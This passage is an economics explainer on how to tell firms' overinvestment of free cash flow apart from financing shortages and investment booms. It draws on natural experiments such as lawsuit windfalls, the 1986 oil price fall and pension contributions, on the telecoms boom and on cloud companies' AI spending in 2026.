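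Depreciation is also a rough estimate of maintenance spending. *Estimating Maintenance CapEx* reports that the median firm's depreciation and amortisation are 25% below its estimated maintenance spending. If the same were true of the firm in the table, maintenance would cost 76 and new investment would be 55, only 5 above the prediction. Richardson included the previous year's investment in the regression to help with the gap between depreciation and maintenance, and it does so if the gap is about the same every year.

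But controlling for the previous year's investment also hides habitual waste. The 6% firm puts about 30 into poor projects every year. If the regression predicts that 60% of last year's new investment will recur, it treats 18 of the 30 as expected investment and only 12 as overinvestment.

The regression makes the differences between actual and predicted investment average zero across all firms. The method can therefore show which firms invested more than others like them, but not whether firms in general invested too much. Because Guariglia and Yang also control for each industry's conditions in each year, their version would have shown no overinvestment on average in the oil industry after 1973.

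### Managers who own shares

If waste causes the cash flow coefficient, it should be smaller where managers own more of the firm, since they would be wasting more of their own money. Hadlock (1998), in *Ownership, Liquidity, and Investment*, found instead that the coefficient rose sharply as insiders' holdings increased from zero, with some evidence that it fell slowly at higher levels. Degryse and de Jong put the turning point at 5% of the shares.

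Hadlock attributed the rise to a shortage of finance. If the earlier firm, which had a true q of 1.5 but was valued by the market at 1.2, sells shares for 20, the buyers get a stake worth about 25. Spending the 20 on a project worth 22 would therefore leave the existing shareholders about 3 worse off, even though the project is worth more than it costs. A manager without shares loses nothing by going ahead, but one who owns 5% loses about 0.15 and has a reason to wait until the firm has the cash.

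The rise in the coefficient as managers' stake grows from zero to 5% is good evidence that waste is not its general cause, because managers would probably not waste more as they owned more. The rise is weaker evidence for a shortage of finance. Managers with shares may pay more attention to new opportunities, and if high cash flow signals such opportunities, their investment will follow cash flow more closely.

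In the Dutch results, by contrast, the coefficient rose with insiders' holdings at low-q firms but not at high-q firms, where Hadlock's explanation should apply. Degryse and de Jong suggested that managers with large stakes are hard to remove and so can waste money safely. Dutch disclosure rules covered only holdings of at least 5%, so the data could not show what happens as a manager's stake rises from zero.

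### Overconfident chief executives

Overconfident managers may waste money without meaning to. Suppose a chief executive overvalues everything in the firm by 30%. A project worth 90 cents per dollar invested looks to him to be worth $1.17, so he spends the firm's own cash on it. He won't sell shares to fund it, because he thinks shares that sell for $1 are worth $1.30. His investment in such projects therefore rises and falls with the firm's cash.

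A manager who overvalues his firm may also turn down good projects. If he overvalues the existing business by 30% but correctly values a new project at $1.10 per dollar invested, he will refuse to fund it by selling shares he considers underpriced. The same manager then overinvests when cash is plentiful and underinvests when it is scarce.

Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, studied the chief executives of large American companies. An executive's job and shares depend on the same company, so a cautious executive would sell some of the stake when possible. They classified executives who persistently failed to do so as overconfident. Investment followed cash flow significantly more closely at these executives' firms, especially those that depended on raising money from shareholders.

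Holding on to shares and options may reflect lower ability as well as overconfidence. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* compares the option-based version of this measure with detailed assessments of executives' personalities. Executives who held their options too long showed traits associated with both. Investment also followed cash flow more closely under less able executives, so some of what looks like overconfidence may be poor judgment about projects.

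### Families, banks and governments

Outside the United States, many listed companies have a controlling owner, and the cash flow coefficient seems to depend on who that is. Klaus Gugler's study of Austrian firms, as described by Degryse and de Jong, found that investment at bank-controlled firms did not rise with cash flow. Family-owned firms seemed to lack finance, while overinvestment was more common at state-controlled firms and in groups where one company controls others through a chain of shareholdings. A German study found that investment followed cash at owner-controlled firms but not at firms run by their managers, which is hard to reconcile with Jensen's theory.

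More evidence on state control comes from Guariglia and Yang's study of Chinese listed companies from 1999 to 2010, when state-owned banks dominated lending and had to support unprofitable state enterprises. Among observations with detailed ownership data, local governments controlled about half, the central government 16%, and private owners the remaining third.

One study divided observations by whether the firm had invested more or less than predicted and whether its free cash flow was positive or negative. Among firms that had underinvested, investment was more sensitive to free cash flow when free cash flow was negative, which the study interpreted as a shortage of finance. Among firms that had overinvested, investment was more sensitive when free cash flow was positive, which the study interpreted as waste.

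Private firms seemed to face tighter financial constraints, and firms controlled by local governments were the most likely to overinvest. Guariglia and Yang blamed weak supervision for the overinvestment. A local government may also want its companies to provide jobs or build up local industry, in which case managers who overinvest are doing what their controlling owner wants.

A 2005 reform in China gives some indication that ownership rules affect overinvestment. Until then, a large part of the shares in listed companies could not be traded freely, so controlling owners had less reason to care about the share price. After the reform began to make these shares tradable, overinvestment became less sensitive to free cash flow at firms controlled by local governments, and the change was larger than at other firms. Comparing the groups helps rule out causes that affected all firms equally, but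 government policy and credit conditions may have changed more for state-controlled firms than for private ones.

The estimates probably understate overinvestment by Chinese firms as a whole. Guariglia and Yang judge each firm's investment against that of other Chinese firms, about half of them controlled by local governments. If most of those firms were overinvesting, the regression's estimate of normal investment would include much of the excess. Total fixed investment in China grew by an average of 22.5% a year between 1999 and 2009, and Guariglia and Yang warned that the economy might be building too much capacity.

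## Using cash windfalls and shortfalls that carry no news about opportunities

Good years usually bring a firm both money and better projects, but occasionally it gains or loses money for reasons unrelated to its current business. For example, a court may award it damages for something a rival did ten years earlier. The award doesn't change the firm's marginal q, so a firm that was already investing the right amount should not change its investment. If it invests more, the cash itself is the likely cause.

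Economists call such an event a natural experiment because it resembles an experiment in which a researcher gives money to some firms and not to others. Sapienza's lecture notes, *Corporate Investment*, single out three studies of this kind, one each on lawsuits, a fall in the oil price and compulsory pension contributions.

### Eleven firms that won lawsuits

Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, started with 110 companies that had won or lost lawsuits between 1980 and 1986. They dropped 76, including 17 that still made the product in dispute, because the award might have changed the firm's prospects, was not in cash, or lacked published details. They then kept only winners with an award about as large as a year's operating income and ten years of company filings, which left 11 firms. Two of these, DASA and San/Bar, had sued AT&T over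 its treatment of telephone products that they no longer made.

After taxes and legal fees, the median award was $8.9 million, or 22% of the firm's assets. The firms had poor prospects, with a median ratio of market to book value of 0.52. That figure may be too high, because investors had often expected the award and market value may already have included it. Subtracting the whole award from market value lowers the median to 0.35 and leaves no firm above 0.6. If average q was a fair guide to the firms' investment opportunities, they should have paid most of the money to shareholders or lenders.

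| Use of the money | Median firm |
|---|---|
| Investment in plant and equipment | Rose by 6% of the award a year |
| Acquisitions, over four years | 101% of the award |
| Long-term debt | Rose by 15% of the award |
| Dividends | No increase |
| Share buybacks | 29% of the award, or 15% more than before |
| Extra cash pay for the top three executives | 16% of the award |

(Each row gives the median separately, so the rows don't add up to 100%.)

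The most troubled firms bought businesses unlike their own. DASA bought oil wells and a credit collection business, and the mining company UNC Resources bought a communications carrier and began training pilots. Four healthier firms mostly bought companies in industries they already knew, spending between 0.9 and 4.9 times their awards.

Several of these purchases failed quickly. DASA sold two of its three new businesses within two years, and Diversified Industries put a major acquisition up for sale within three. Pennzoil, which had won $2.3 billion from Texaco after costs, started two new lines of business and closed the larger one two years later.

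Little of the money reached ordinary shareholders. Most of the buybacks were from large outside shareholders who might have challenged the managers. Berkey Photo paid more than the market price for the 16% stake of its largest shareholder, who three months earlier had been planning to increase that stake to 45%. Two firms paid out a large part of their award as dividends, and in both, the managers and their families owned many of the shares.

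A shortage of finance explains some of what the firms did. Jamesbury began building a plant for new products, and its market value rose by 1.2 times the award within three days, as one would expect if the money let it start a good project it couldn't otherwise afford. Other firms used their awards to close operations. Seven of the 11 had discontinued no operations in the two years before the award, and only one discontinued none in the two years after. San/Bar dismissed 45% of its employees by the end of the first year, and Conrac's restructuring cost 96% of its award. Redundancy pay and environmental clean-up are expensive, so a firm without cash may have to keep a bad business running, which an outsider could easily mistake for overinvestment.

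### How much eleven firms can show

Seven of the 11 firms made acquisitions. Even if the 11 were a random sample of low-q firms, the share of all such firms that would do the same could be anywhere from about 31% to 89%. Sapienza doubts that the result applies to firms in general, and Blanchard and colleagues agree that their sample is too small for definite conclusions. But Jensen's theory makes its clearest prediction about low-q firms like these, so the study is a fair test of the theory even though it provides little evidence about growing companies.

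The lack of comparison firms is a more serious problem. Blanchard and colleagues compared each firm with its own past, and takeovers were common in the mid-1980s. Six of the firms spent more on acquisitions, relative to their assets, in the four years from the award than in the previous four, but four spent less. Dynamics spent 4.9 times its award on acquisitions, or 41% of its assets, but it had spent 34% of its assets on them in the previous four years. A wave of takeovers could account for much of that spending, but it doesn't explain the rise in executives' pay or the decision to buy out particular shareholders.

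The evidence on whether the spending paid off is also uncertain. Blanchard and colleagues estimated what each firm would have been worth after three years if it had put its research, investment and acquisition money into an account of similar risk earning 10%. The median firm was worth $31 million less than that. The loss depends on how much spending a firm is assumed to need just to maintain its value, and under their two other assumptions the median loss was $20 million and $55,000. Jensen's estimate for General Motors used the same method and has the same weakness.

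San/Bar, Conrac and Jamesbury made no significant acquisitions after their awards, and all three merged with other companies within three years. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that managers may spend a windfall badly because a firm with idle cash attracts bidders. A takeover threat could then cause waste, whereas Jensen expected it to force managers to pay out cash.

### Oil companies' other businesses in 1986

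A fall in the price of oil reduces every oil company's cash at once. Lamont (1997), in *Cash Flow and Investment*, used the 1986 price collapse to study oil companies' non-oil businesses, such as chemicals. The collapse should not have made those businesses' own projects worse, so if they invested less, the likely reason was that their parent companies had less cash.

The sample had 26 companies with 39 non-oil divisions. Because company accounts don't show a division's physical assets, Lamont measured investment as a percentage of sales. He then adjusted each division's change in investment by subtracting the median change at divisions in the same industry whose owners did not extract oil. If an oil company's chemical division cut investment from 8% of sales to 6% while the median chemical business went from 8% to 7.5%, the adjusted cut would be 1.5% of sales.

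Most of the non-oil divisions had more cash flow of their own in 1986 than in 1985. They still reduced investment significantly compared with their industries. The average division cut it by 1.46% of sales and the median division by 0.95%.

This design fails if the oil price affected the divisions other than through their parent company's cash flow. A division that sells to drillers loses customers when drilling stops. Comparing a division with its industry removes effects shared by all its rivals, but not local ones. A division in Texas could lose sales because nearby oil workers had lost their jobs, while rivals in other states were unaffected. The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Cheap oil lowers a chemical maker's costs, so worse prospects are less likely to explain a cut in its investment.

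The cuts were concentrated in divisions that the rest of the company had subsidised in 1985. Lamont concluded that cash-rich oil companies had been supporting weak businesses. If so, the fall in the oil price ended some waste. But growing businesses also need outside money, and five of the 39 divisions had invested more than their pre-tax income in 1985. Schnure (1997), in the Federal Reserve paper *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, points out that 69% of firms in the same industries had done so that year. By that standard, the divisions were investing cautiously.

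Schnure's main objection is that most of these companies weren't short of cash. If a shortage had forced them to cut investment, their total investment should have fallen by less than their cash flow, because they had money to spare in 1985 and would have used that up first. Only 12 of the 26 fit this description:

| What happened between 1985 and 1986 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Cash flow rose | 6 |
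| Cash flow fell but investment rose | 1 |
| Investment fell by more than cash flow | 7 |
| Investment fell by less than cash flow | 12 |

Unocal's cash flow fell by $128 million but its investment fell by $665 million, so it had more money left for its other divisions. Fourteen of the companies bought back shares in 1986, and the average company raised its dividends by $30 million, compared with $9 million in 1985. Their combined cash and securities rose from $25.0 billion to $31.5 billion, but USX and Royal Dutch/Shell accounted for 94% of that increase, and half of the companies ended the year with less cash.

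Schnure makes a good case that most of these companies were not short of finance. His conclusion that oil cash flow had no significant effect on the non-oil divisions is harder to accept, because it leaves those divisions' cuts unexplained. Managers may have set every division's budget by the company's earnings, the kind of excessive caution that Kaplan and Zingales suspected, or they may have stopped supporting poor projects. The buybacks that Jensen described at Phillips, Unocal and Arco cost between $3.5 billion and $5.0 billion each in 1985, so some of these three companies' cuts in 1986 may have been due to the cost of restructuring rather than the price of oil.

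### Compulsory pension contributions

Many American companies keep a fund to pay the fixed pensions they have promised their workers. If the fund falls too far short, the law requires the company to add money. Rauh's *Investment and Financing Constraints* (2006) used the fact that the required payment doesn't rise smoothly as the shortfall grows.

Suppose a simplified pension rule requires no extra payment from a company whose fund covers at least 80% of its pension promises, and otherwise requires the company to pay in a fifth of the gap each year. A company that has promised 100 and holds 81 pays nothing, while one that holds 79 has to pay 4.2. The two companies probably have similar prospects, so a difference in their investment is good evidence of the effect of cash. Comparing companies with large and small pension deficits would be less informative, because a struggling company tends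 to have both a large deficit and few good projects.

Rauh found, in a large sample, that capital spending fell when compulsory pension contributions rose, even after allowing for the link between a company's pension deficit and its prospects. Spending also fell when contributions rose only because of unexpected movements in asset markets. The effect was clearest at companies that seemed financially constrained, judging by features such as their credit ratings.

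In *Threshold Events and Identification* (2012), Tor-Erik Bakke and Toni Whited found that this result came from a small number of companies that had very large pension deficits and differed sharply from the rest of the sample. Among companies near the thresholds in the funding rules, they found that compulsory contributions affected research spending, hiring and credit to customers, but not capital spending.

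Bakke and Whited's comparison is more reliable because the companies are more alike, but it is a weaker test of large shocks. In the simplified rule, a company with 79 pays 4.2 and one with 50 pays 10, and a company might cover the smaller payment without changing its building plans. Both studies find that companies respond to losing cash, but Bakke and Whited's results make it doubtful that an ordinary company cuts its plant spending.

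*Pension funding constraints and corporate expenditures* (2013) found that dividends at British companies in the FTSE 350 share index fell strongly when pension contributions rose. After a 2004 law imposed stricter funding rules, both dividends and investment became more sensitive to contributions.

### Why a cut after a shortfall is ambiguous

Even if Rauh was right that required pension contributions reduce capital spending, the cut wouldn't show whether the lost projects were good. A pension contribution reduces what a company owes its workers, so it works much like paying off debt. Suppose a dollar of contributions stops a dollar of investment. At a 10% cost of capital, shareholders gain 40 cents if the project would have earned 6% a year forever and lose 50 cents if it would have earned 15%.

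The stronger response at companies with poor credit ratings suggests a shortage of finance, because a company with good credit can borrow to cover the payment. But a wasteful company with good credit can also borrow and keep wasting money, so the pension test would not detect the waste.

A windfall is a clearer test of waste when the firm has poor prospects. Such a firm has few good projects waiting for cash, so if it spends the money on expansion, a shortage of finance is an unlikely explanation. The same spending by a firm with good prospects would be weak evidence, since the firm might have been waiting for the money. The lawsuit study is therefore better evidence of waste than the oil and pension studies, although it is by far the smallest.

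### A protocol for a new case

1. Find a gain or loss of cash that comes from outside the firm's current business, such as damages for an old wrong or a change in pension rules. Measure it after taxes and fees. It should be large compared with a year's operating income, or ordinary changes in the firm's spending will hide its effect.
2. Establish when managers and investors first expected it. Pennzoil's investors foresaw a large settlement well before it was final, and managers who expect money can start spending it early.
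3. Check that the firm's opportunities didn't change. The event should concern a product the firm no longer sells or a practice that has already ended. Analysts' forecasts of the firm's ordinary earnings shouldn't move with the news, and q should stay about the same once the windfall is subtracted from market value.
4. Choose comparison firms in the same industry with a similar size, q, debt and cash before the event. Their investment and acquisitions should have followed much the same path as the firm's in earlier years.
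5. Follow the money through every use for at least four years. HKUST (2012) describes a study by Sudipto Dasgupta, Thomas Noe and Zhen Wang, who found that firms first use extra cash to reduce debt and build up reserves, and invest more only later. A researcher who stopped after a year would wrongly conclude that investment hadn't responded.
6. Find out how the new projects and purchases performed, including whether the firm soon sold or closed them.

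For the fifth step, every dollar has to go somewhere, so the effects on all the uses must add up to the size of the shock. Chang, Opie and colleagues, in *The Evolution of Corporate Uses of Cash Flow*, estimate the uses of ordinary cash flow together in this way, and they find that the response of investment has not declined in recent decades, contrary to other recent research. The same accounting works for a single firm. Suppose a firm with a q of 0.5 receives a windfall of 100, and the comparison firms' figures are scaled to its size:

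| Use of cash, change over four years | Firm | Comparison firms | Effect of the windfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant and equipment | +25 | +10 | 15 |
| Acquisitions | +70 | +5 | 65 |
| Cash balance | +30 | +5 | 25 |
| Dividends and buybacks | +15 | +5 | 10 |
| Executive pay | +5 | 0 | 5 |
| Debt repaid | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| Total | 125 | 25 | 100 |

After receiving 100, the firm still borrowed another 20, put 80 into expansion, and gave shareholders 10. Because it had few good projects to begin with, this looks like waste unless the acquisitions earn their cost of capital. The 25 it kept in cash is harder to interpret. According to Almeida and Campello, who updated an earlier study with American data for 1971 to 2019, firms that face financing constraints save part of any extra cash flow and other firms don't. If the firm had instead closed loss-making plants and repaid debt, a shortage of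 finance would be the better explanation.

One firm's acquisitions can jump for many reasons, so the last check is to repeat the calculation for each comparison firm as if it had received the windfall. Suppose there are 20 comparison firms and none has a jump as large as 65. If the windfall had no effect, the firm that received it would have about a 5% chance of showing the largest jump of the 21.

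## Telling overinvestment from an investment boom

Cash windfalls unrelated to a firm's investment prospects are rare. More often, an industry's cash and prospects rise together, and its firms all start building at once. In an investment boom, they build because they and their investors expect the new capital to be profitable. Managers who overinvest also spend heavily, so a boom and overinvestment can look the same in the accounts.

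### How the measures should differ

In a boom, share prices usually rise first because investors expect profits from capital that firms have yet to build, and this raises q. Firms then want to invest more than they earn, so they cut buybacks, borrow and sell shares. In Jensen's theory, an overinvesting firm instead pays for its poor projects out of profit.

| Measure | Investment boom | Overinvestment of free cash flow |
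|---|---|---|
| q when the spending starts | Above 1 and rising | Low, unless market power or a profitable old business holds it up |
| Outside money | Lenders and shareholders supply part of it | Little, because the firm's own profits are enough |
| Payout | Falls as spending rises | Low although good projects are scarce |
| Cash flow coefficient at low-q firms | Near zero | Clearly positive |
| Share returns in later years | Normal if the forecasts were right | Poor, especially at firms with high cash flow and little debt |
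| Spending after prospects worsen | Drops quickly | Continues while the cash lasts |

The last row draws on the oil companies of the early 1980s. A firm that based its investment on its prospects would have cut exploration sooner than they did.

Outside money is the most useful of these measures, but it can mislead. Lenders may fund a poor project because the firm's existing business can repay them even if the project fails. Buyers of new shares may also pay too much. The overvalued companies that worried Jensen in 2005 would have a high q, raise outside money and pay out little, as would firms in a sound boom.

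### Telecoms in the late 1990s

The American telecoms industry shows how poor a guide q can be in a boom. According to Couper, Hejkal and Wolman's *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (2003), new technology and new regulation set off heavy investment from 1997, and market forecasts became very uncertain and proved very inaccurate. Capital spending by publicly traded telecoms companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002. WorldCom, Global Crossing and many smaller firms went bankrupt. Mark Doms's *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment* (Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, 2004), the source of these spending figures, calls the industry "the poster child of overinvestment".

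Worldwide, the telecom industry built up more than $1 trillion of debt and its shares lost $4 trillion of their value, according to Noam (2006). Those losses suggest how highly investors had valued the networks. A company with capital of 100 and a market value of 300 in 1999 would have had a q of 3 and counted as a firm with plenty of good projects. If it then spent another 100 on cable and the whole business turned out to be worth 60, its q would have been 60/200, or 0.3, by 2002. A test that looks for overinvestment only at low-q firms would have passed the company while it was building and flagged it after it had stopped.

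The outside-money measure would have failed too, because lenders and shareholders supplied the funds willingly. Two measures did reflect the losses. Share returns were terrible, but only after the money had been spent. Spending also fell by more than half in two years, as one would expect after a boom that had gone wrong. However, that drop doesn't show that managers had recognized their mistake, since firms with heavy debts and collapsing share prices could no longer raise money.

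Whether an investment boom was overinvestment depends on what managers could have known when they invested. Suppose a network costs 100 to build. There is a 40% chance that demand soars and the network is worth 250, and a 60% chance that it is worth only 20. Its expected value is 112, so its marginal q is 1.12 and the firm should build it. The firm still has a 60% chance of losing 80% of its investment, so a poor result is weak evidence of a poor decision.

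Adding more firms to the sample doesn't help much in telling overinvestment from an investment boom. Averaging 400 dividend announcements removes most of the noise because each firm's news is largely independent of the others'. But 400 telecoms firms building for the same future customers will mostly succeed or fail together, so they amount to something closer to one observation than to 400.

An industry can also build too much without any manager intending it. If customers need only one more network and five firms each build one, four of the networks may be nearly worthless, even if none of the firms is an empire builder. Each firm may have been right that the market could support a new network and wrong only about what its rivals would do.

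### How much of the wider technology boom was justified

Telecoms companies were only part of a larger surge in spending on computers, software and communications equipment. American firms' real investment in these goods grew by about 24% a year from 1995 to 2000. Doms estimated how much of this followed from economic conditions by using a Federal Reserve model in which firms buy equipment according to what a year's use of it costs:

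**User cost = price × (interest rate + depreciation − price change)**

Suppose a computer costs $1,000 and loses 10% of its value a year through wear, the interest rate is 5%, and computer prices fall by 20% a year. A year's use costs 1,000 × (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.20), or $350. The next year, an equally good machine costs $800, and a year's use costs $280. Some tasks that weren't worth computerising at $350 are now worthwhile, so firms buy more machines without anyone becoming more optimistic.

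The model fitted well until 1998. It predicted growth of 24.4% a year for 1994 to 1998, and investment grew by 25.2%. A gap opened in 1999, when the model predicted 14.7% and investment grew by 20.5%. In 2001, it predicted a rise of 7.9%, but investment fell by 7.8%. Doms estimated that telecoms companies accounted for most of the increase in 2000 and more than two-thirds of the fall in 2001.

As with Richardson's measure for individual firms, the gap between actual and predicted investment includes anything the model leaves out, so Doms also looked at productivity. If firms had bought a lot of useless equipment, total factor productivity, which measures how much the economy produces from its labour and capital, should have been lower than expected, but it grew faster during and after the boom. He concluded that overinvestment was concentrated in telecoms and internet start-ups. An average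 over all firms would have hidden that one industry wasted much of its capital while most of the large increase in investment was justified.

### Why accounting free cash flow doesn't settle the question

A similar argument is now under way about the large cloud companies building data centres for AI. In July 2026, analysts expected Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle to spend about $730 billion on capital that year, up from the $485 billion they had forecast in January. Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that analysts expected the five firms' yearly capital spending to rise by $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, but their operating cash flow by only $340 billion. Oracle's capital spending was 174% of its operating cash flow in the year to May 2026, up from 47% four years earlier.

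Commentators often treat falling free cash flow as a sign that these companies are spending too much. They mean accounting free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital spending. Jensen's free cash flow subtracts only the profitable projects, so the two can move in opposite directions. Oracle's operating cash flow was $32.0 billion and its capital spending $55.7 billion. The table works out Jensen's measure under two assumptions about its projects (in billions of dollars, treating all operating cash as available for investment):

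| | All the spending is profitable | Only $20 billion of it is profitable |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| Capital spending | 55.7 | 55.7 |
| Accounting free cash flow | −23.7 | −23.7 |
| Jensen's free cash flow | None | 12.0 |
| Overinvestment | 0 | 35.7 |

Oracle's accounting free cash flow is the same whether its spending is an investment boom or overinvestment. If it is a boom, Oracle has good projects and too little cash of its own to fund them. If it is overinvestment, Oracle has wasted $12 billion of its own cash and another $23.7 billion that it took from reserves, lenders or shareholders.

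The accounting figure for free cash flow also moves for reasons unrelated to investment. Alphabet reported free cash flow of −$9.1 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which included a $5.2 billion payment of a European Union fine and spending on inventory of the AI chips it has started selling to other companies (王, 2026, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, Yicai).

### The cloud companies' results for 2026

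*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four largest of these firms together spent more than $210 billion on capital in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and plan to spend $720–740 billion for the year. The table gives the third-quarter figures in billions of dollars. Microsoft's figure includes equipment it leases, so it isn't quite comparable with the others.

| Company | Capital spending | Accounting free cash flow | Payout and outside money |
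|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 75.9 | −33.5 | Raised 48.1 of long-term debt; no dividend, and no buybacks since 2022 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | −9.1 | Raised 29 of debt and 12.4 from share sales; no buybacks in 2026 |
| Meta | 34.9 | −2.1 | No buybacks in 2026 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | +18.6 | Bought back 4.4 of shares |

A rough calculation puts Alphabet's standard Tobin's q far above 1. Its shares fell by about 13% after its results, wiping out half a trillion dollars, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The company was therefore still worth about $3.4 trillion. That is more than one and a half times everything that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together have ever spent on capital, which Fitzgerald puts at a little over $2 trillion. Alphabet's total q would be lower, because that measure also counts research and software, and Alphabet has a great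 deal of both.

Alphabet's q is too high to indicate overinvestment under the usual test, but that doesn't show that the data centres are worth what they cost. Search advertising accounts for much of Alphabet's value, so average q would stay high through years of poor projects, as it would for the earlier firm whose old business was worth three times its cost.

The five firms, including Oracle, generated $542.9 billion of operating cash in the first nine months of 2026 and spent $556.9 billion on capital. They returned 9.3% of their cash to shareholders, down from 27.4% a year earlier and the lowest share in at least 15 years (Murugaboopathy, 2026, *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, Reuters). By the same figures, capital spending rose by about $280 billion from the year before. Extra operating cash matches about $122 billion of that increase, and lower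 payouts match $65 billion. The remaining $93 billion or so had to come from reserves, borrowing or share sales.

Spending therefore rose by about $2.30 for each extra dollar of cash flow. This figure compares only two years, so it isn't a regression coefficient, but managers who spend whatever comes in would not produce a figure above 1. The firms spent their own cash first, then cut buybacks, then raised outside money. Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen's financing hierarchy predicts this order for firms with more projects than cash.

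The five firms' debt had doubled to $350 billion by July (Dina, 2026, *Big Tech's AI debt hits $350bn and heads to Europe*). *Alphabet raises $4.19 billion in Canadian bond offering* (The News International) reports that Alphabet increased its planned share offering to $84.75 billion in June and that Meta announced plans in October to raise about $97.5 billion. Managers who want to avoid scrutiny don't usually sell shares on this scale, and neither do overconfident managers, who think their shares are worth more than the market price.

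Outside funding is weaker evidence that an investment is profitable when it comes from the company's suppliers. Finance.ua reports that the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are backing Meta's data centre plan. A supplier that gains from Meta's purchases has a reason to help pay for them even if the data centres lose money.

*Tech-Anleihen* (2026) reports that in September companies with AI-related debt paid about 1.15 percentage points more than the government to borrow, against 0.78 for highly rated companies in general. For most of the previous decade, technology companies had paid less than average. Asianet Newsable's *AI Debt Binge Hits a Wall* reports that Wells Fargo bankers have also seen investors react badly to single bond issues above about $25 billion. The extra 0.37 points cost a borrower only $93 million a year on $25 billion, and the quantity of new bonds could explain the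 difference. It does show that lenders outside the firms are now pricing their plans, a check that Jensen's oil companies could avoid.

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet together lost almost $900 billion of market value after their third-quarter results. Investors reacted best to Microsoft, which had spent less than planned. These reactions appear to fit Jensen's prediction that shares fall on news of heavier spending, but other news came out on the same days. Microsoft's cloud revenue beat expectations, and it underspent only because suppliers delivered late. Alphabet's advertising revenue fell short, and its managers admitted that AI answers don't yet earn as much from advertisers as ordinary search links.

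The loss is also hard to attribute to waste alone. It exceeds everything the four firms plan to spend in 2026, so even if investors judged all of that spending worthless, part of the loss would remain unexplained. They may have marked down later years' spending or the older businesses as well.

Measuring later returns will take several years, and even then a fall in share prices wouldn't settle whether firms had overinvested. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, cite a finding by Greenwood and colleagues that a sharp rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely but doesn't necessarily lower average returns. They argue for judging AI investment layer by layer. In their view, the largest listed infrastructure firms have real revenue behind their prices, while some data-centre developers and start-ups look more like a bubble. The telecoms boom supports that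 approach, since its waste was concentrated in particular industries.

On these measures the cloud companies look much more like firms in a boom than like Jensen's free-cash-flow firms, but the telecoms companies would have looked the same in 1999.

### What the data centres have to earn

The forecast that spending will rise by $1.57 for each extra dollar of yearly cash flow doesn't show whether firms are overinvesting, because it leaves out the return on the new capital. It compares a cost that firms pay once with income they may receive for years. If the $730 billion for 2026 bought equipment that lasts five years, the equipment would need to bring in about $193 billion a year to break even at a 10% cost of capital. If it lasted only three years, it would need to bring in about $294 billion a year.

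Analysts expect the five firms' yearly cash flow to be $340 billion higher in 2027 than in 2025. If most of the increase came from the new data centres, it would comfortably cover the $193 billion but barely cover $294 billion, and the firms' 2027 spending would also need to earn a return. The calculation is crude, because buildings last longer than chips and some of the spending replaces old equipment, which maintains cash flow rather than raising it. Even so, a useful life of three years instead of five is enough to turn a good investment into overinvestment, and nobody yet knows how long the newest chips will stay useful.

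Cloud companies' accounts don't help much, because they don't separate AI income from the rest. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) instead models a typical AI data centre. At the prices and usage rates of the time, it estimated short payback periods and revenue from new data centres on a scale similar to the investment. This favourable result is the nearest thing here to an estimate of marginal q. But it assumes that customers will keep paying similar prices while capacity grows very quickly, and the telecoms forecasts went wrong on the same kind of assumption.

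Signed orders give some protection against overinvestment. Microsoft had $677 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of September, 73% more than a year earlier. But contracts protect the seller only if customers can pay, and some large customers are AI developers that depend on investors' money. Carpinelli and colleagues note that Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and that Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, which runs its models largely on Amazon's cloud. When a cloud company funds its own customer, part of the revenue from that customer is money the company itself invested.

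The clearest evidence may come if prospects worsen. The telecoms firms had to stop investing when outsiders stopped funding them, but the five cloud companies generate enough cash to keep spending roughly $700 billion a year without outside investors' approval. If the market value of their AI businesses fell, a cut in spending would support the boom explanation, while continued spending would start to resemble the overinvestment of the oil companies in the early 1980s.

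### Does capital as a whole pay out more than it absorbs?

Economists have also asked whether an entire country invests too much. In 1989, Andrew Abel, Gregory Mankiw, Lawrence Summers and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a test that doesn't require share prices or an estimate of q. It compares an economy's total capital income each year with its total investment that year. If capital income always exceeds investment, the economy doesn't have too much capital.

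Consider an economy with capital of 300 that grows by 3% a year, while 5% of its capital wears out. To keep capital growing in step with the economy, it must invest 8% of 300, or 24. If capital earns 6% after depreciation, its income before depreciation is 11% of 300, or 33, which leaves 9 for people to spend. If capital earns only 2%, its income is 21, and the economy has to put in 3 more than it gets out every year. People could then consume more now and in every later year by keeping less capital. In general,

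**Capital income − investment = (return on capital − growth rate) × capital**

so in steady growth the test comes down to whether the return on capital exceeds the economy's growth rate.

Abel and his co-authors found that capital income exceeded investment in the United States in every year they examined, going back to 1929, and in the other large economies they studied, including Japan. François Geerolf later rechecked the result with better data on land rents and self-employment income. National accounts can count both as capital income, but nobody invested to create land, and much of what self-employed people earn is pay for work. If 6 of the 33 in the example were land rent and 5 were pay for work, capital would earn 22 against investment of 24, and the economy would fail the test. With these corrections, Geerolf found that no advanced economy clearly passes, and that Japan and South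 Korea have plainly accumulated too much capital.

A country's firms could pass the test and still overinvest in Jensen's sense. The firm that earns 6% on its capital and keeps half its profit makes 60, invests 30 and pays out 30, so it passes easily, although every dollar it invests is worth only 60 cents. The economy-wide test compares the return on capital with growth, which here is 3%, while shareholders compare it with a cost of capital of 10%. Projects that earn between 3% and 10% therefore waste shareholders' money without making the economy fail the test.

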